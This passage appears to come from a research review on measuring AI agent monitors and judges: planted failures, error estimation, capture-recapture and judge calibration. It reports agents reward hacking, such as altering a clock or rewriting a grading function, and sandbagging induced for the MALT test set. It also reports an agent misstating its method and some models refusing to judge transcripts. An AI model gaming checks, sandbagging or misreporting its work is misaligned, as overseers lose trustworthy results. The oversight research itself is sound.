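The standard Seaquest instructions asked for checks but did not mention that the program would later run alone. For a new group of 16 Codex sessions, Cao and colleagues added one paragraph explaining that the game might change without notice, that nobody would be watching, and that only a failed check could call the agent back. It also warned that an alarm in an unchanged game would call the agent back unnecessarily.

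Under the blind changes, the 16 new programs missed 6% of failures, compared with 69% for 16 programs written under the standard instructions. Alarms on unchanged episodes rose from 6% to 10%. All 16 new programs checked that rescues kept happening within a time limit, and none of the standard ones did. Without that check, the new programs would have missed 70% of failures, so the paragraph led Codex to add a new kind of check but did not improve the old kind.

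In AppWorld, misses fell from 95% to 0%. There were no alarms on unchanged days, and alarms on 9% of cases that had changed but still worked. A program there has no direct way to check whether its report is right, so Codex had it fetch the same information in more than one way and compare the answers. For example, the program checked a filtered list against the result of filtering the full list itself. The researchers had predicted in writing that the misses would persist in both tasks, and they report that both predictions were wrong.

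The paragraph did little for the three open models that received it in AppWorld. Qwen3.8-27B missed 94% of failures without it and 84% with it, while gemma-4-31B's miss rate rose from 86% to 100%. Mistral-Medium-3.5 appeared to get worse, from 51% to 87%, but half of its standard programs raised an alarm every day whether or not anything had changed, so they caught failures only by accident.

Two other attempts to improve Codex's detectors had weaker results. When the researchers asked it to write a monitor that recorded every kind of object and the range of every number, the monitors missed no failures but raised alarms on 99.8% of unchanged episodes. When they gave it both the added paragraph and a tool for testing its program under five sample changes, the monitors missed 17% of failures, compared with 6% with the paragraph alone.

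### What the missed failures cost

To test how much a late or missing alarm hurts performance, Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day, and measured how much of its normal success each program achieved over the ten days. If nobody called the agent, the programs achieved 35% in Seaquest and 37% in the server task. The figures were 46% and 56% when the programs' own checks triggered the call, and 81% and 83% when the general monitor did. Replacing Codex with a hypothetical perfect repairer, while keeping the programs' own checks, added only one and three percentage points.

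The general monitor's extra alarms also had the drawback of calling the agent more often. In the server task, the monitor called it in 83% of changed deployments, including those where the program still worked, compared with 42% for the programs' own checks. The monitor was still the better choice until one repair session cost as much as 3.7 days of normal operation. The Seaquest gain may be overstated, because the replay allowed only one session per deployment and a false alarm before the change used it up. When the researchers stopped counting these early false alarms toward the limit, the monitor's advantage over the programs' own checks fell from 35 percentage points to 21. The monitor also helps less if the agent is poor at repairs. For Mistral-Medium-3.5 in the server task, it raised the result only from 38% to 46%.

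### Who writes the failures

The programs' own Seaquest checks missed 39% of the 57 failures under the nine changes that the researchers wrote, and 59% of the 111 failures under the blind changes. The researchers were developing a detector when they wrote the nine changes, which may have influenced their choices.

The size of this gap depends heavily on two of the blind changes. In one, the submarine's torpedoes destroyed divers, and in the other, divers swam away. The checks missed 34 of the 40 failures that these two changes caused. Without those failures, the checks would have missed 31 of 71, or 44%, close to the 39% they missed on the researchers' changes. Blind writers may have thought of harder cases, which is one reason to use them, but there are too few changes to show that the researchers' own are reliably easier.

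More evidence comes from software tests that language models write for their own code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written. Tests that a model wrote from the task description alone caught 25% of the faults, while tests it wrote after seeing the faulty code caught 14%. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the effect.

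In *Coding Triangle* (2025), when a model wrote both the inputs and the expected answers for its tests, the pass rate of its own solutions was up to 40% higher than on the true test cases. When the model wrote only the inputs and correct solutions supplied the answers, the pass rate was at most 5% higher. The model's mistakes about the right answers therefore seem to have inflated the pass rate more than its choice of inputs did.

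A test writer's skill may matter more than its independence. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examined code repairs after a change in a software library. Tests by the small model Qwen3-8B let through 24% of wrong repairs, compared with 7% for tests by a separate writer who had not seen the repairs. But when several models tested each other's repairs, a model's tests let through 16.1% of its own wrong repairs on average and 18.7% of those by other models.

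In Cao and colleagues' study, Codex wrote most of the programs and also the blind changes. It did so in separate sessions, but the same model might overlook the same things in both. The researchers' nine changes are a partial check on this. Codex's programs with the added paragraph missed only 4% of 50 failures under these changes, so their good result does not depend on Codex having written the test.

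Even a skilled writer may leave out unusual conditions. In *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,320 tests generated by four language models. The tests concentrated on ordinary inputs and expected behaviour, a bias also found in tests written by people, and often left unusual values and error handling unchecked. It would be sensible to instruct the blind writer to plant failures in these areas too.

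### How closely planted failures resemble natural ones

Planted failures are useful only if a detector that catches them also catches failures that occur naturally. The evidence for this from ordinary software is fairly good. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) summarises studies in which test suites that caught more mutants (small planted faults) also tended to catch more real faults. But in the same studies, about 27% of real faults could not be linked to the commonly used mutants, and another study found that real faults are typically more complex. Faults planted by hand can also make a test suite look worse than it is, according to earlier research cited in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018).

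The evidence for AI agents is thinner and less encouraging. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, built monitors that learn from healthy runs and tested them mainly on planted failures. In nine sets of real agent runs, the main monitor caught between 48% and 100% of planted loops, in which an agent repeats itself. On natural failures, the monitors caught one of three cases of invented information. Without recalibration, they also did worse than chance at ranking failing runs as more suspicious than healthy ones. The numbers are small and the work has a single author, but the results suggest that a score on planted failures may not carry over to natural ones.

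Some failures are hard to plant. Dubey could not make an agent invent a figure by altering a live run, and had to wait for it to happen. A study designed to collect such cases produced two in 55 runs, short of the planned minimum of ten.

Mohammadi let a language model operate the support desk for 60 runs, and a rule-based checker found 13 failures, in all of which the agent stopped too early. The judge that checked every step caught 6 of the 13, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted early stops. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as if it had resolved the request. The program that planted faults never produced this pattern. The same model operated the desk and judged the runs, which may have contributed to the misses.

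Planted failures can also be too similar. In the study by Cao and colleagues, five of the 25 changes in the first set for Seaquest caused 187 of the 295 failures, counting programs with and without checks. In the set used to measure repair, three changes caused 102 of 107 failures. Twenty programs that fail under one change give much less information than twenty different failures, because a check that misses one of them will probably miss the others. When the researchers accounted for this by resampling the changes as well as the programs, AppWorld was the only task in which they could be confident that the checks missed more than half of all failures. An appendix lists the results for each Seaquest change, so readers can see which ones determine the total.

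The selection of changes also affected the repair results. The researchers left out one Seaquest change because no frozen program could complete a rescue under it, though a repaired program might have done so. If they had included it as 40 unrepairable failures, the share of failures missed and then repaired would have been 47% instead of 64%. Both figures count programs without checks as raising no alarm.

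A tester who plants failures also chooses how many of each kind to plant. Mohammadi planted 50 of each of six faults, but every failure the checker found in the live runs was of one kind. The miss rate for each kind can still be informative, but the overall miss rate depends on the mix the tester chose. Correcting it requires an estimate of how often each kind occurs in live runs.

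## Estimating errors when the right answers are unknown

A test on planted failures shows which faults a detector misses, but not how many it misses in daily use, because nobody knows which live records contain failures. A team can estimate that number by reading a random sample of records, correcting the alarm rate for the detector's known errors, or comparing the findings of two auditors.

### Sampling the runs without an alarm

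In the 1,000-run example, the detector raises no alarm on 935 runs a day, and 4 of those contain a violation. Reviewers who read only the alarms will never see these 4. To find them, someone has to draw runs at random from the 935 and read each one as carefully as a flagged run.

The share of violations among the unflagged runs is 4 in 935, or about 0.43%. If a reviewer reads n unflagged runs, drawn over many days, the chance of seeing at least one violation is

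1 − (1 − 0.0043)ⁿ,

which reaches 95% when n is about 700.

Even 700 runs give only a rough measurement. Suppose 3 of them, or 0.43%, contain a violation, which implies 4 misses a day. Since the detector catches 16 violations a day, the estimated miss rate is 4 in 20, or 20%. But because the count is so small, the 95% confidence interval is about 1 to 12 misses a day, or a miss rate of 5% to 42%.

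A sample with no violations only puts an upper limit on how common they are. If none of n randomly drawn runs contains a violation, the true share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (the rule of three). After 300 clean runs, up to 1% of the unflagged runs could still contain a violation. At 1%, the detector would be missing 9 violations a day, more than a third of the total.

Few organisations read this much. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports, from an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, that people review roughly thirty summaries a week in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal coding agents. At that pace, 700 readings would take about 23 weeks, and the agents or the detector would probably change in the meantime. A summary may also leave out the violation. OpenAI uses a model to monitor about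 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but that figure doesn't measure how many failures the monitor catches.

Reviewers can read a small enough set of records in full. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) did this in *Catching One in Five* for their company's agent, which takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A program generated the test conversations, a language-model judge scored them, and a separate pass-or-fail gate decided which ones had failed. In one batch, the gate passed all 100 conversations, but reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them.

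Reading the unflagged conversations also showed that the problem arose because the gate ignored the judge's scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the gate again passed every one, although the judge had noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. By a keyword count, 114 of these notes described an order confirmed wrongly or a cart with the wrong contents. The judge could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it marked 113 of the 114 as brand-voice problems. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so a better judge would not have changed the result.

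### Correcting the alarm rate

If a team already knows its detector's error rates, it can estimate the number of violations from the number of alarms. Alarms come from violations that the detector catches and from sound runs that it wrongly flags. With b, m and f again standing for the base rate, miss rate and false-alarm rate, the share of runs with an alarm is

p = b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f.

In the example, this is 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.065, or 65 alarms in 1,000 runs. Solving for b gives

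b = (p − f) / (1 − m − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 and long used to correct medical test results. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language-model judges, with error rates measured on a calibration set of cases that people have labelled. The paper uses the share of sound cases that the judge correctly passes, 1 − f, instead of f, so the example becomes (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.015 / 0.75 = 2%.

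A small error in the assumed false-alarm rate spoils the result. The true number of violations in every row below is 20.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Assumed share of violations caught | Estimated violations per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 20 |
| 4% | 80% | 33 |
| 6% | 80% | 7 |
| 7% | 80% | −7 |
| 5% | 70% | 23 |
| 5% | 90% | 18 |

An error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate by about two thirds, while an error of ten points in the share of violations caught changes it by only about a tenth. The false-alarm rate matters more because 49 of the 65 alarms are false, and the formula subtracts these to estimate the number of violations.

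Measuring the false-alarm rate precisely takes many labelled cases. If a detector wrongly flags 10 of 200 sound runs, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 9%. To estimate it to within half a percentage point, the team would need about 7,300 sound runs.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of items from different reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 87.1% of the similar ones and wrongly matched 3.2% of the others. The researchers used these rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The 3.2% comes from 3 errors in 94 pairs, so the true rate could be between about 1% and 9%. The researchers allowed for this by varying both error rates at random when they calculated their confidence intervals. They also assumed that the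 rates held for pairs of reviews written by people, although the labelled set contained none, and call this assumption plausible but untested.

The estimate can also be negative when the alarm rate is below the false-alarm rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes. Researchers often replace negative estimates with zero, which removes errors in one direction and keeps those in the other. In simulations of antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that, mainly for this reason, the corrected estimate was too high when at most 5% of people had antibodies and the test's false-alarm rate was 5% or more. The 1,000-run example falls in this range. Even if the team knew the error rates exactly, chance alone would move the daily count between about 51 and 79 alarms on most days, and the estimated base rate between 0.1% and 3.9%. A team that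 averages daily estimates should therefore keep the negative ones.

The correction also depends on how well the detector separates failures from sound cases, because it divides by the share of failures caught minus the false-alarm rate. This difference is 0.75 in the example. The estimate becomes unstable when the difference is small, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). At 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the alarm rate would move the estimate by ten points. At a minimum, the judge must flag failures at a higher rate than sound cases, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026).

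The formula cannot produce an estimate for a detector that never raises an alarm. Zhang and colleagues' gate caught none of the 23 defects and raised no false alarms, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. For batches in which the gate did report failures, they calculate that the true rate was three to six times the reported one. This multiplier is rough because their detection rate counts recurring patterns of defects, whereas the gate counts conversations.

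The measured error rates must also hold for the records under study. If the detector in the example caught 80% of planted violations but only 40% of natural ones, a team that used the 80% rate would estimate 9 violations instead of 20.

If people can review the alarms, they can estimate the number of violations without knowing the false-alarm rate. In the example, reviewers would confirm 16 of the 65 alarms. If the detector catches 80% of violations, the estimated total is 16 / 0.80 = 20. A ten-point error in the 80% figure would change the estimate only to 18 or 23.

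People can also label a random sample of all runs, flagged or not, and use the detector only to refine the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes one such method, PPI++:

estimate = share of failures in the sample + λ × (alarm rate in all records − alarm rate in the sample).

Suppose people find 12 violations in 500 runs, or 2.4%, and the detector flagged 7% of these runs but only 6.5% of all runs. The sample then probably contains slightly too many violations, so the method lowers the estimate. The size of the correction depends on the weight λ, which is larger when alarms follow real failures more closely. Here most alarms are false, so the best λ is about 0.24 and the estimate falls only to 2.3%. The method doesn't require the detector's error rates to be fixed, but people have to label new runs for each system.

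Outside auditors often have no access to live records. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports a test of whether WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations, could take their place. For three GPT-5 models, the rates of undesirable behaviour estimated from WildChat were, on average, within about a factor of three of the rates in OpenAI's own traffic. That is accurate enough to distinguish a behaviour that occurs in 1 conversation in 100 from one that occurs in 1 in 10,000, but not to show whether a repair has halved a behaviour's rate.

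### Comparing two auditors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers use the same method, *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

Suppose that auditor A reports 20 defects in a system and auditor B reports 15, and that 12 appear on both lists. B found 12 of A's 20, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all defects, then its 15 findings are 60% of the total, and the total is

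20 × 15 / 12 = 25.

Together the auditors found 20 + 15 − 12 = 23 defects, so about 2 remain. A alone found 8, B alone found 3, and both found the other 12, which also gives an estimate of 8 × 3 / 12 = 2 remaining defects.

*Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) describes how managers use this estimate to decide whether to stop an inspection. A larger share of defects found by only one inspector implies that more remain. The paper gives four inspectors as the minimum for suitable results, so comparing two auditors gives only a rough indication.

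The calculation assumes that the auditors' detections are independent, meaning that B is no more likely to find a defect that A found than one that A missed. This assumption fails if some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose that a system has 40 defects, 20 easy and 20 hard, and that each auditor finds 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. On average, each reports 20 defects, of which 16.4 are shared. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24 defects in all, so the auditors appear to have found almost everything, but about 16 defects remain. This can happen even if the auditors don't copy each other, as long as they find the same defects difficult.

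The estimate leaves out any kind of defect that neither auditor can detect. If the first example had 15 more defects like this, the two lists and the estimate of 25 would stay the same, but the true total would be 40. Language models trained on similar text may well miss the same kinds of defects.

Auditors with different specialities cause the opposite error. If one looks mainly for security faults and the other for slow code, they may share only 3 findings, and the estimate rises to 20 × 15 / 3 = 100.

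Some versions of the method relax the assumptions. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) sorts them into four types by whether they allow defects to differ in how easy they are to find and testers to differ in skill. The calculation for A and B allows for different skill but treats all defects as equally easy to find. Versions that allow some defects to be harder to find would reduce the error in the example of easy and hard defects. But they can't reveal a kind of defect that every auditor always misses, because it never appears in any list.

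The lists also need checking before anyone compares them. If A and B each have 3 false findings, with none in common, removing them lowers the estimate from 25 to 17 × 12 / 12 = 17. Someone must also decide which findings describe the same defect. If a strict reader matches 10 pairs instead of 12 in the original lists, the estimate rises from 25 to 30.

*Context Engineering* (2026) leaves the independence assumption unexamined. In this practitioner's record, 110 of 200 results passed at the first attempt, which the paper treats as a 55% chance that a single review tool detects a defect. Two independent tools would then catch 1 − 0.45 × 0.45, or about 80%, of defects. But the share of results accepted at the first attempt is not the share of defects detected. Even if 55% were right, two tools that always missed the same defects would still catch only 55% together.

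An agent may also claim to have used capture-recapture without doing so. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to estimate, from small samples and on a fixed budget, how many different valuable documents a group of sources contained. The instructions recommended capture-recapture because the sources held many copies of the same documents. The agent named the method in its answer but scaled up from about thirty documents per source, without using the digital fingerprints it had already downloaded, which could have identified the copies. An automated critic noticed this from the record of the run. The repaired estimate was closer but still too high. A reader can check for this mistake by asking for the number of findings on each list and the number shared, which the calculation requires.

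### Auditing the discarded findings

Many detectors produce more candidate findings than they report. Suppose that the company in the 1,000-run example adds a second model to filter the 65 daily alarms. The filter keeps 20, of which 10 are real violations. Precision rises from 25% to 50%, and reviewers have much less to read. But the filter also discards 6 real violations, which raises the miss rate from 20% to 50%. If the company reports only the error rate of the findings it kept, the filter will look like an improvement.

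Kwon calls the remedy a *drop audit*. The final stage of Kwon's code-review pipeline reopens the discarded findings and checks whether any were real. The pipeline doesn't mark a run as complete until it has checked every discarded finding.

A drop audit needs far fewer readings than a search through all the unflagged runs. In the example, 6 of the 45 discarded alarms are real, so a random sample of 21 gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The same chance of seeing a violation that never triggered an alarm requires a sample of 700. The drop audit cannot replace that larger sample because it covers only cases that triggered an alarm.

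Kwon points out that filtering improves precision only if it removes wrong findings at a higher rate than correct ones. A filter that discarded 45 alarms at random would leave precision at about 25% and raise the miss rate to about 75%. An earlier version of Kwon's pipeline kept a finding only if models from different families agreed on it. The error rate fell, but the yield dropped from 8 to 6. Kwon treats this as an anecdote because it happened once and without a control. The later study covers only eight files of code, and a second model, not a person, rechecked a sample of the scoring. The case for the drop audit therefore rests more on the arithmetic than on a measured benefit.

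The developers of Alibaba's Open Code Review recognised the same risk. Kwon reports that they warn the filter in its instructions that a wrong comment wastes a few seconds of a reviewer's time, while deleting a correct one loses a finding without anyone noticing. The filter therefore keeps uncertain comments. Alibaba also measures missed defects on a benchmark of 1,505 known issues. But the filter keeps no record of its deletions in live use, so nobody can run a drop audit on it.

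Human reviewers discard findings too. In their largest batch, Zhang and colleagues raised 147 suspected issues, confirmed 85 and refuted 22. They neither confirmed nor refuted the other 40, some of which may be real. They call this process human review but describe a verifier "prompted to *refute* each finding", which suggests that language models did part of the work.

### AI auditors on human-labelled transcripts

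*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, October 2026) is a pilot study of whether AI auditors can find misbehaviour in the records of other AI agents. The study was prompted by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR had used AI agents to read the records of a large security incident and warned that these agents might have made undetected errors. The pilot repeats a test that METR had published a year earlier.

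For that test, METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of AI agents at work on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,014 harmless and 1,676 with a behaviour of interest. Only about 170 of the 1,676 occurred naturally, including 103 cases of *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a good score by breaking the rules of the task.

METR produced the other 1,505 cases on purpose, mostly of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag, then had another model remove mentions of the instruction from Claude's recorded reasoning. METR had looked for natural sandbagging and found only agents that gave up early, which may have innocent explanations.

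Nobody reviewed the remaining 8,229 transcripts in full, and METR presumes that they are harmless. From the reviewed set, it estimates that this is wrong for about 6% of them. About 490 transcripts would then contain an undetected behaviour, nearly three times the number of natural cases METR had identified.

METR warns that the share of transcripts with a given label does not show how common the behaviour is. Its staff found reward hacking by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and using models to sort transcripts. These methods find cases quickly, but estimating the true rate requires a random sample.

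METR then gave the reviewed transcripts to several models, which read each one in pieces and scored it from 0 to 10. METR set the threshold so that 5% of harmless transcripts triggered an alarm, roughly as many as its staff could review during an evaluation. At this threshold, the best models caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. They only had to distinguish misbehaviour from entirely harmless transcripts, which is easier than distinguishing it from other odd behaviour.

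Some of the missed cases were obvious. One agent had to make a program run faster but instead altered the clock so that measured times shrank by a factor of 1,000. The auditor o4-mini scored this transcript 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. When METR hid the agents' reasoning, detection of sandbagging got worse, probably because some sandbagging doesn't show in an agent's actions.

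Hall and Thompson tested two of the original auditors (GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano) and three newer ones (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash). At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest caught nearly all of the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. All the auditors recognised a case in which OpenAI's o3 rewrote the grading function so that every submission passed.

Two more models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to judge the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A company that switched its auditor to one of these models could be left with no monitoring.

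The progress on reward hacking is encouraging, though it is based on only about a hundred natural cases. Detection of sandbagging barely changed in a year, even with much stronger auditors. METR produced nearly all of the sandbagging cases with instructions and considers many of them obvious, so the detection rate for natural sandbagging could be lower.

A 5% false-alarm rate seriously burdens reviewers when there are many runs to audit. If 1,000 of an operator's million agent runs involved reward hacking, an auditor that caught every case would also flag 49,950 sound runs. Reviewers could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for flagging a run, but they would then miss more reward hacking.

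Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are not suitable where it is important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is on average. Such estimates are less reliable for rare misbehaviour. METR's 5% false-alarm rate, based on 1,014 harmless transcripts, is uncertain by about 1.3 percentage points in either direction. By the Rogan–Gladen formula, this makes the estimated rate of misbehaviour uncertain by about 1.6 points. The auditors could therefore measure a behaviour that occurs in 10% of runs fairly well, but they could not use the alarm rate alone to distinguish one that occurs in 1% of runs from one that never occurs. For rare behaviour, people would have to read a sample of the alarms and count the real ones.

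## Revising the detector without fitting it to known cases

A team that has planted failures or read samples of live records has a list of cases its detector got wrong. Revising the detector to handle those cases may not help with new ones, because it may come to rely on features that happen to mark the known cases, such as the wording of one error message, instead of whatever makes them failures. This is called *overfitting*.

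### The revision procedure

Six steps reduce the risk.

1. *Collect confirmed errors of both kinds.* Someone reads each suspected miss and false alarm and confirms it. Working from misses alone would push the detector towards flagging everything. The team also sets some labelled cases aside as a held-out set, which whoever revises the detector never sees.
2. *Name the defect behind each group of errors.* Ten missed cases may share one parsing fault. Others may come from wrong labels or unclear criteria, and then the detector itself may need no change.
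3. *Change one thing.* If two changes go in together and one helps while the other hurts, the total can hide both effects.
4. *Test on the held-out set.* The team counts misses and false alarms separately, and does so for each criterion.
5. *Compare the result with the noise of the unchanged detector.* A language-model judge can give different verdicts on the same records from one run to the next. Running the old version several times shows how far its score moves by itself, and a gain smaller than that is not evidence of improvement.
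6. *Record the new version.* The record holds the prompt, the model, the threshold, the version of the labels and the scores before and after. Once someone has approved the change, the team runs both versions on the same stored records.

*AutoRefine* (2026) automates much of this for judges that assess code changes. The judge scores 125 to 127 labelled changes, and a language model reads every disagreement between judge and label and proposes edits to the prompt. Each new reason to fail a change must come with a reason to pass one, which keeps the judge from drifting towards rejecting everything. A cap on the prompt's length limits how many special cases it can include. *AutoRefine* uses separate cases to choose which prompt to keep, and stops after at most five rounds.

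The procedure needs labels in the same form as the detector's output, and these are often missing. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) draws on ten sets of test cases, but only the code-quality set produced a score that the researchers could compare with a human score, so they used only that set for their six rounds of judge calibration.

### What each change can repair and damage

| Change | What it repairs | What it can damage |
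|---|---|---|
| Wider coverage | Failures that no check examines | Every added check brings its own false alarms |
| Rewritten criteria | Misreadings by a judge, or vague instructions | Verdicts on other criteria in the same prompt |
| New threshold | A detector that ranks cases well but draws the line in the wrong place | Fewer misses usually mean more false alarms, and the reverse |
| Second-stage judge | Errors among the cases that it reviews | Correct verdicts that it overturns |
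| Retrained model | Misreadings that survive every rewriting of the prompt | Any verdict that used to be right, and any threshold set for the old model |

In the 1,000-run example, suppose the team adds a check that catches all 4 missed violations but has its own 5% false-alarm rate. If the two checks err independently, false alarms rise from 49 a day to about 96. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, work through the same problem for RiskGate, their proposed monitor for AI agents. With k independent checks, each with false-alarm rate f, the chance of at least one false alarm on a sound case is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ. Five checks at 5% give about 23%. Keeping the total at 5% requires lowering each check's rate to 1%, which makes each check miss more failures.

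Rewriting a judge's prompt can improve its judgments on one criterion and worsen them on another. In *Who judges the judges?* (2026), researchers added five labelled examples per criterion to the prompts of four small models. Three of them then agreed more often with the reference labels, by 5.1 to 11.8 percentage points. The fourth, qwen3:1.7b, had its agreement rise by 43.7 points on spotting prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material that a model reads) and fall by 30 points on human oversight. Its overall agreement fell by only 0.2 points, which hid both changes. The test had only 44 usable cases, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

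Changing a detector's threshold can only separate cases that the detector already scores differently. Changing the threshold did not fix the Seaquest checks that Cao and colleagues studied, but telling the agent what its checks were for did.

The reason to retrain a detector is to fix faults that better instructions do not remove. The small judges in *Who judges the judges?* tended to confuse text that describes a prompt injection with text that follows one. The researchers suspect that fixing this requires further training, but they did not test it. Because retraining can change any verdict, a retrained detector needs to repeat the whole test, not just the cases that prompted the change.

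### How much of a gain is noise

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, describe how they calibrated a judge. They trained small language models on text to which another model had added short first-person comments, based on a written set of values called a constitution. They needed a judge of comment quality to choose the model that would write about 51 million comments.

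Six of the co-authors first wrote 120 reviews of 83 comments. Each review scored a comment from 1 to 5 on relevance, specificity, tone and grounding in the constitution, and either accepted or rejected it. The judge, Kimi K2.5, used the same four criteria and accepted a comment if its scores averaged at least 4 and none was 2 or lower. An AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 then helped the researchers revise the judge's prompt about 50 times.

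They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which discounts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and pₑ is the share expected if each accepted cases at random at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Suppose that judge and reviewers each accept two thirds of the comments. By chance they would agree on 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3, or 56%. If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is about 0.55. A judge that accepted every comment would agree with these reviewers 67% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

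Over the revisions, kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.55, and final agreement on whether to accept was about 80%. If both sides accepted two thirds of the comments throughout, agreement rose from 72% to 80%, or by about ten of the 120 reviews.

Minder and colleagues also found that kappa for the same prompt could vary by about 0.13 between runs. How much of the 0.18 gain this could explain depends on what the 0.13 measures. If it is the difference between the worst and best runs, noise could account for at most 0.13 of the gain, leaving 0.05. If it is a typical difference between two runs, some differences will be larger, and noise alone would produce a rise of 0.18 or more about one time in seven, assuming normally distributed scores.

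The comparison rests on more than two runs, which makes pure noise a less likely explanation. Kappa climbed over a long series of revisions, and the researchers report 0.55 as the result, although it peaked at 0.62. They tested changes one at a time and did not pursue small movements in kappa. Teams can detect small improvements by averaging several runs of each version, since averaging four runs halves the noise.

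Averaging does not make up for having too few labelled cases. With 120 reviews, the 95% confidence interval around a kappa of 0.55 is roughly 0.39 to 0.71. The researchers held back a quarter of the documents, but they report no separate kappa for that quarter in their account of the calibration. They also kept adding and discussing reviews while the criteria changed, and they call the figures illustrative.

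They rejected edits that gave the right score for the wrong reason. Suppose a reviewer rejects a comment because it only summarises the text, and an edited judge rejects it because it cites no article of the constitution. The verdicts match, so kappa rises. But if the next summary includes a citation, the judge will accept it. Comparing the judge's stated reasons with the reviewers' notes can expose such an edit before a new case does. This check can still miss bad edits, because the reasons a model writes down may not be what determined its score.

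After calibration, the researchers froze the judge, and an agent improved the prompts of four candidate models against it. The judge accepted 95.4% of the winner's comments, but it still disagreed with the reviewers on about one decision in five, and any mistaken preference it had could have shaped the winning prompt.

### Past incidents and worn-out test sets

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) contains a case of overfitting. The researchers scored 540 model outputs for faithfulness to the input, then revised the prompt of a judge model, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, to bring its scores closer to theirs. When they tested it on 108 held-out outputs, DeepSeek's weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, fell from 0.555 to 0.350. Another model, Kimi, scored 0.712 on the first set and 0.711 on the second, and the researchers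 made it their main judge. The revisions had probably fitted the prompt to DeepSeek's particular mistakes on the 540 outputs.

The fall might not have shown if the held-out set had been very small. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that a judge's agreement with human scores rose from 0.80 to 0.86 after optimisation on 20 labelled cases. The test used ten cases. Each score was 0, 0.5 or 1, so a half-point change on one case moves the average for a criterion by 0.05. The gain of 0.06 is little more than one such change per criterion.

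Detectors written after an incident are especially prone to overfitting, because the incident supplies many similar records. Kwon's list of quota messages had a similar weakness and missed two real ones that were worded differently. If a team revises a detector using seven of an incident's ten bad runs and tests it on the other three, the three will resemble the seven and the test will be too easy. Holding out whole incidents, or every incident after a certain date, gives a better test. Minder and colleagues similarly split their reviews by document, which kept all reviews of one document on the same side. Old incidents remain useful as a regression test, meaning a set of cases that every new version must still get right, but passing it is little evidence of how the detector will do on the next incident.

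A held-out set also becomes less reliable with reuse. Suppose a detector gives the right verdict on 80% of all cases, and a team tests 50 equally accurate revisions on the same 100 held-out cases. If the revisions make their errors independently, their scores will vary by chance around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best will score about 89% on average. On fresh cases, it would average 80%. With 1,000 held-out cases, the best would still score about 83%. Revisions of one prompt tend to make the same errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

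Information can also leak when someone reads the held-out cases that the new version got wrong and writes a rule for them, which turns them into training cases. The team can limit the leak by giving the reviser only the totals and by counting how many times anyone has used the set. It can also use one set to choose among revisions and keep another for a single final test, as Cao and colleagues did with their general monitor.

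### Correcting reviewers and judge together

In a system that changes every week, even a well-guarded test set goes out of date. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta keeps renewing the labels for a judge of customer-service agents. The judge decides whether a conversation failed and why, for example because the agent handled it badly or because the business never supplied the information the agent needed.

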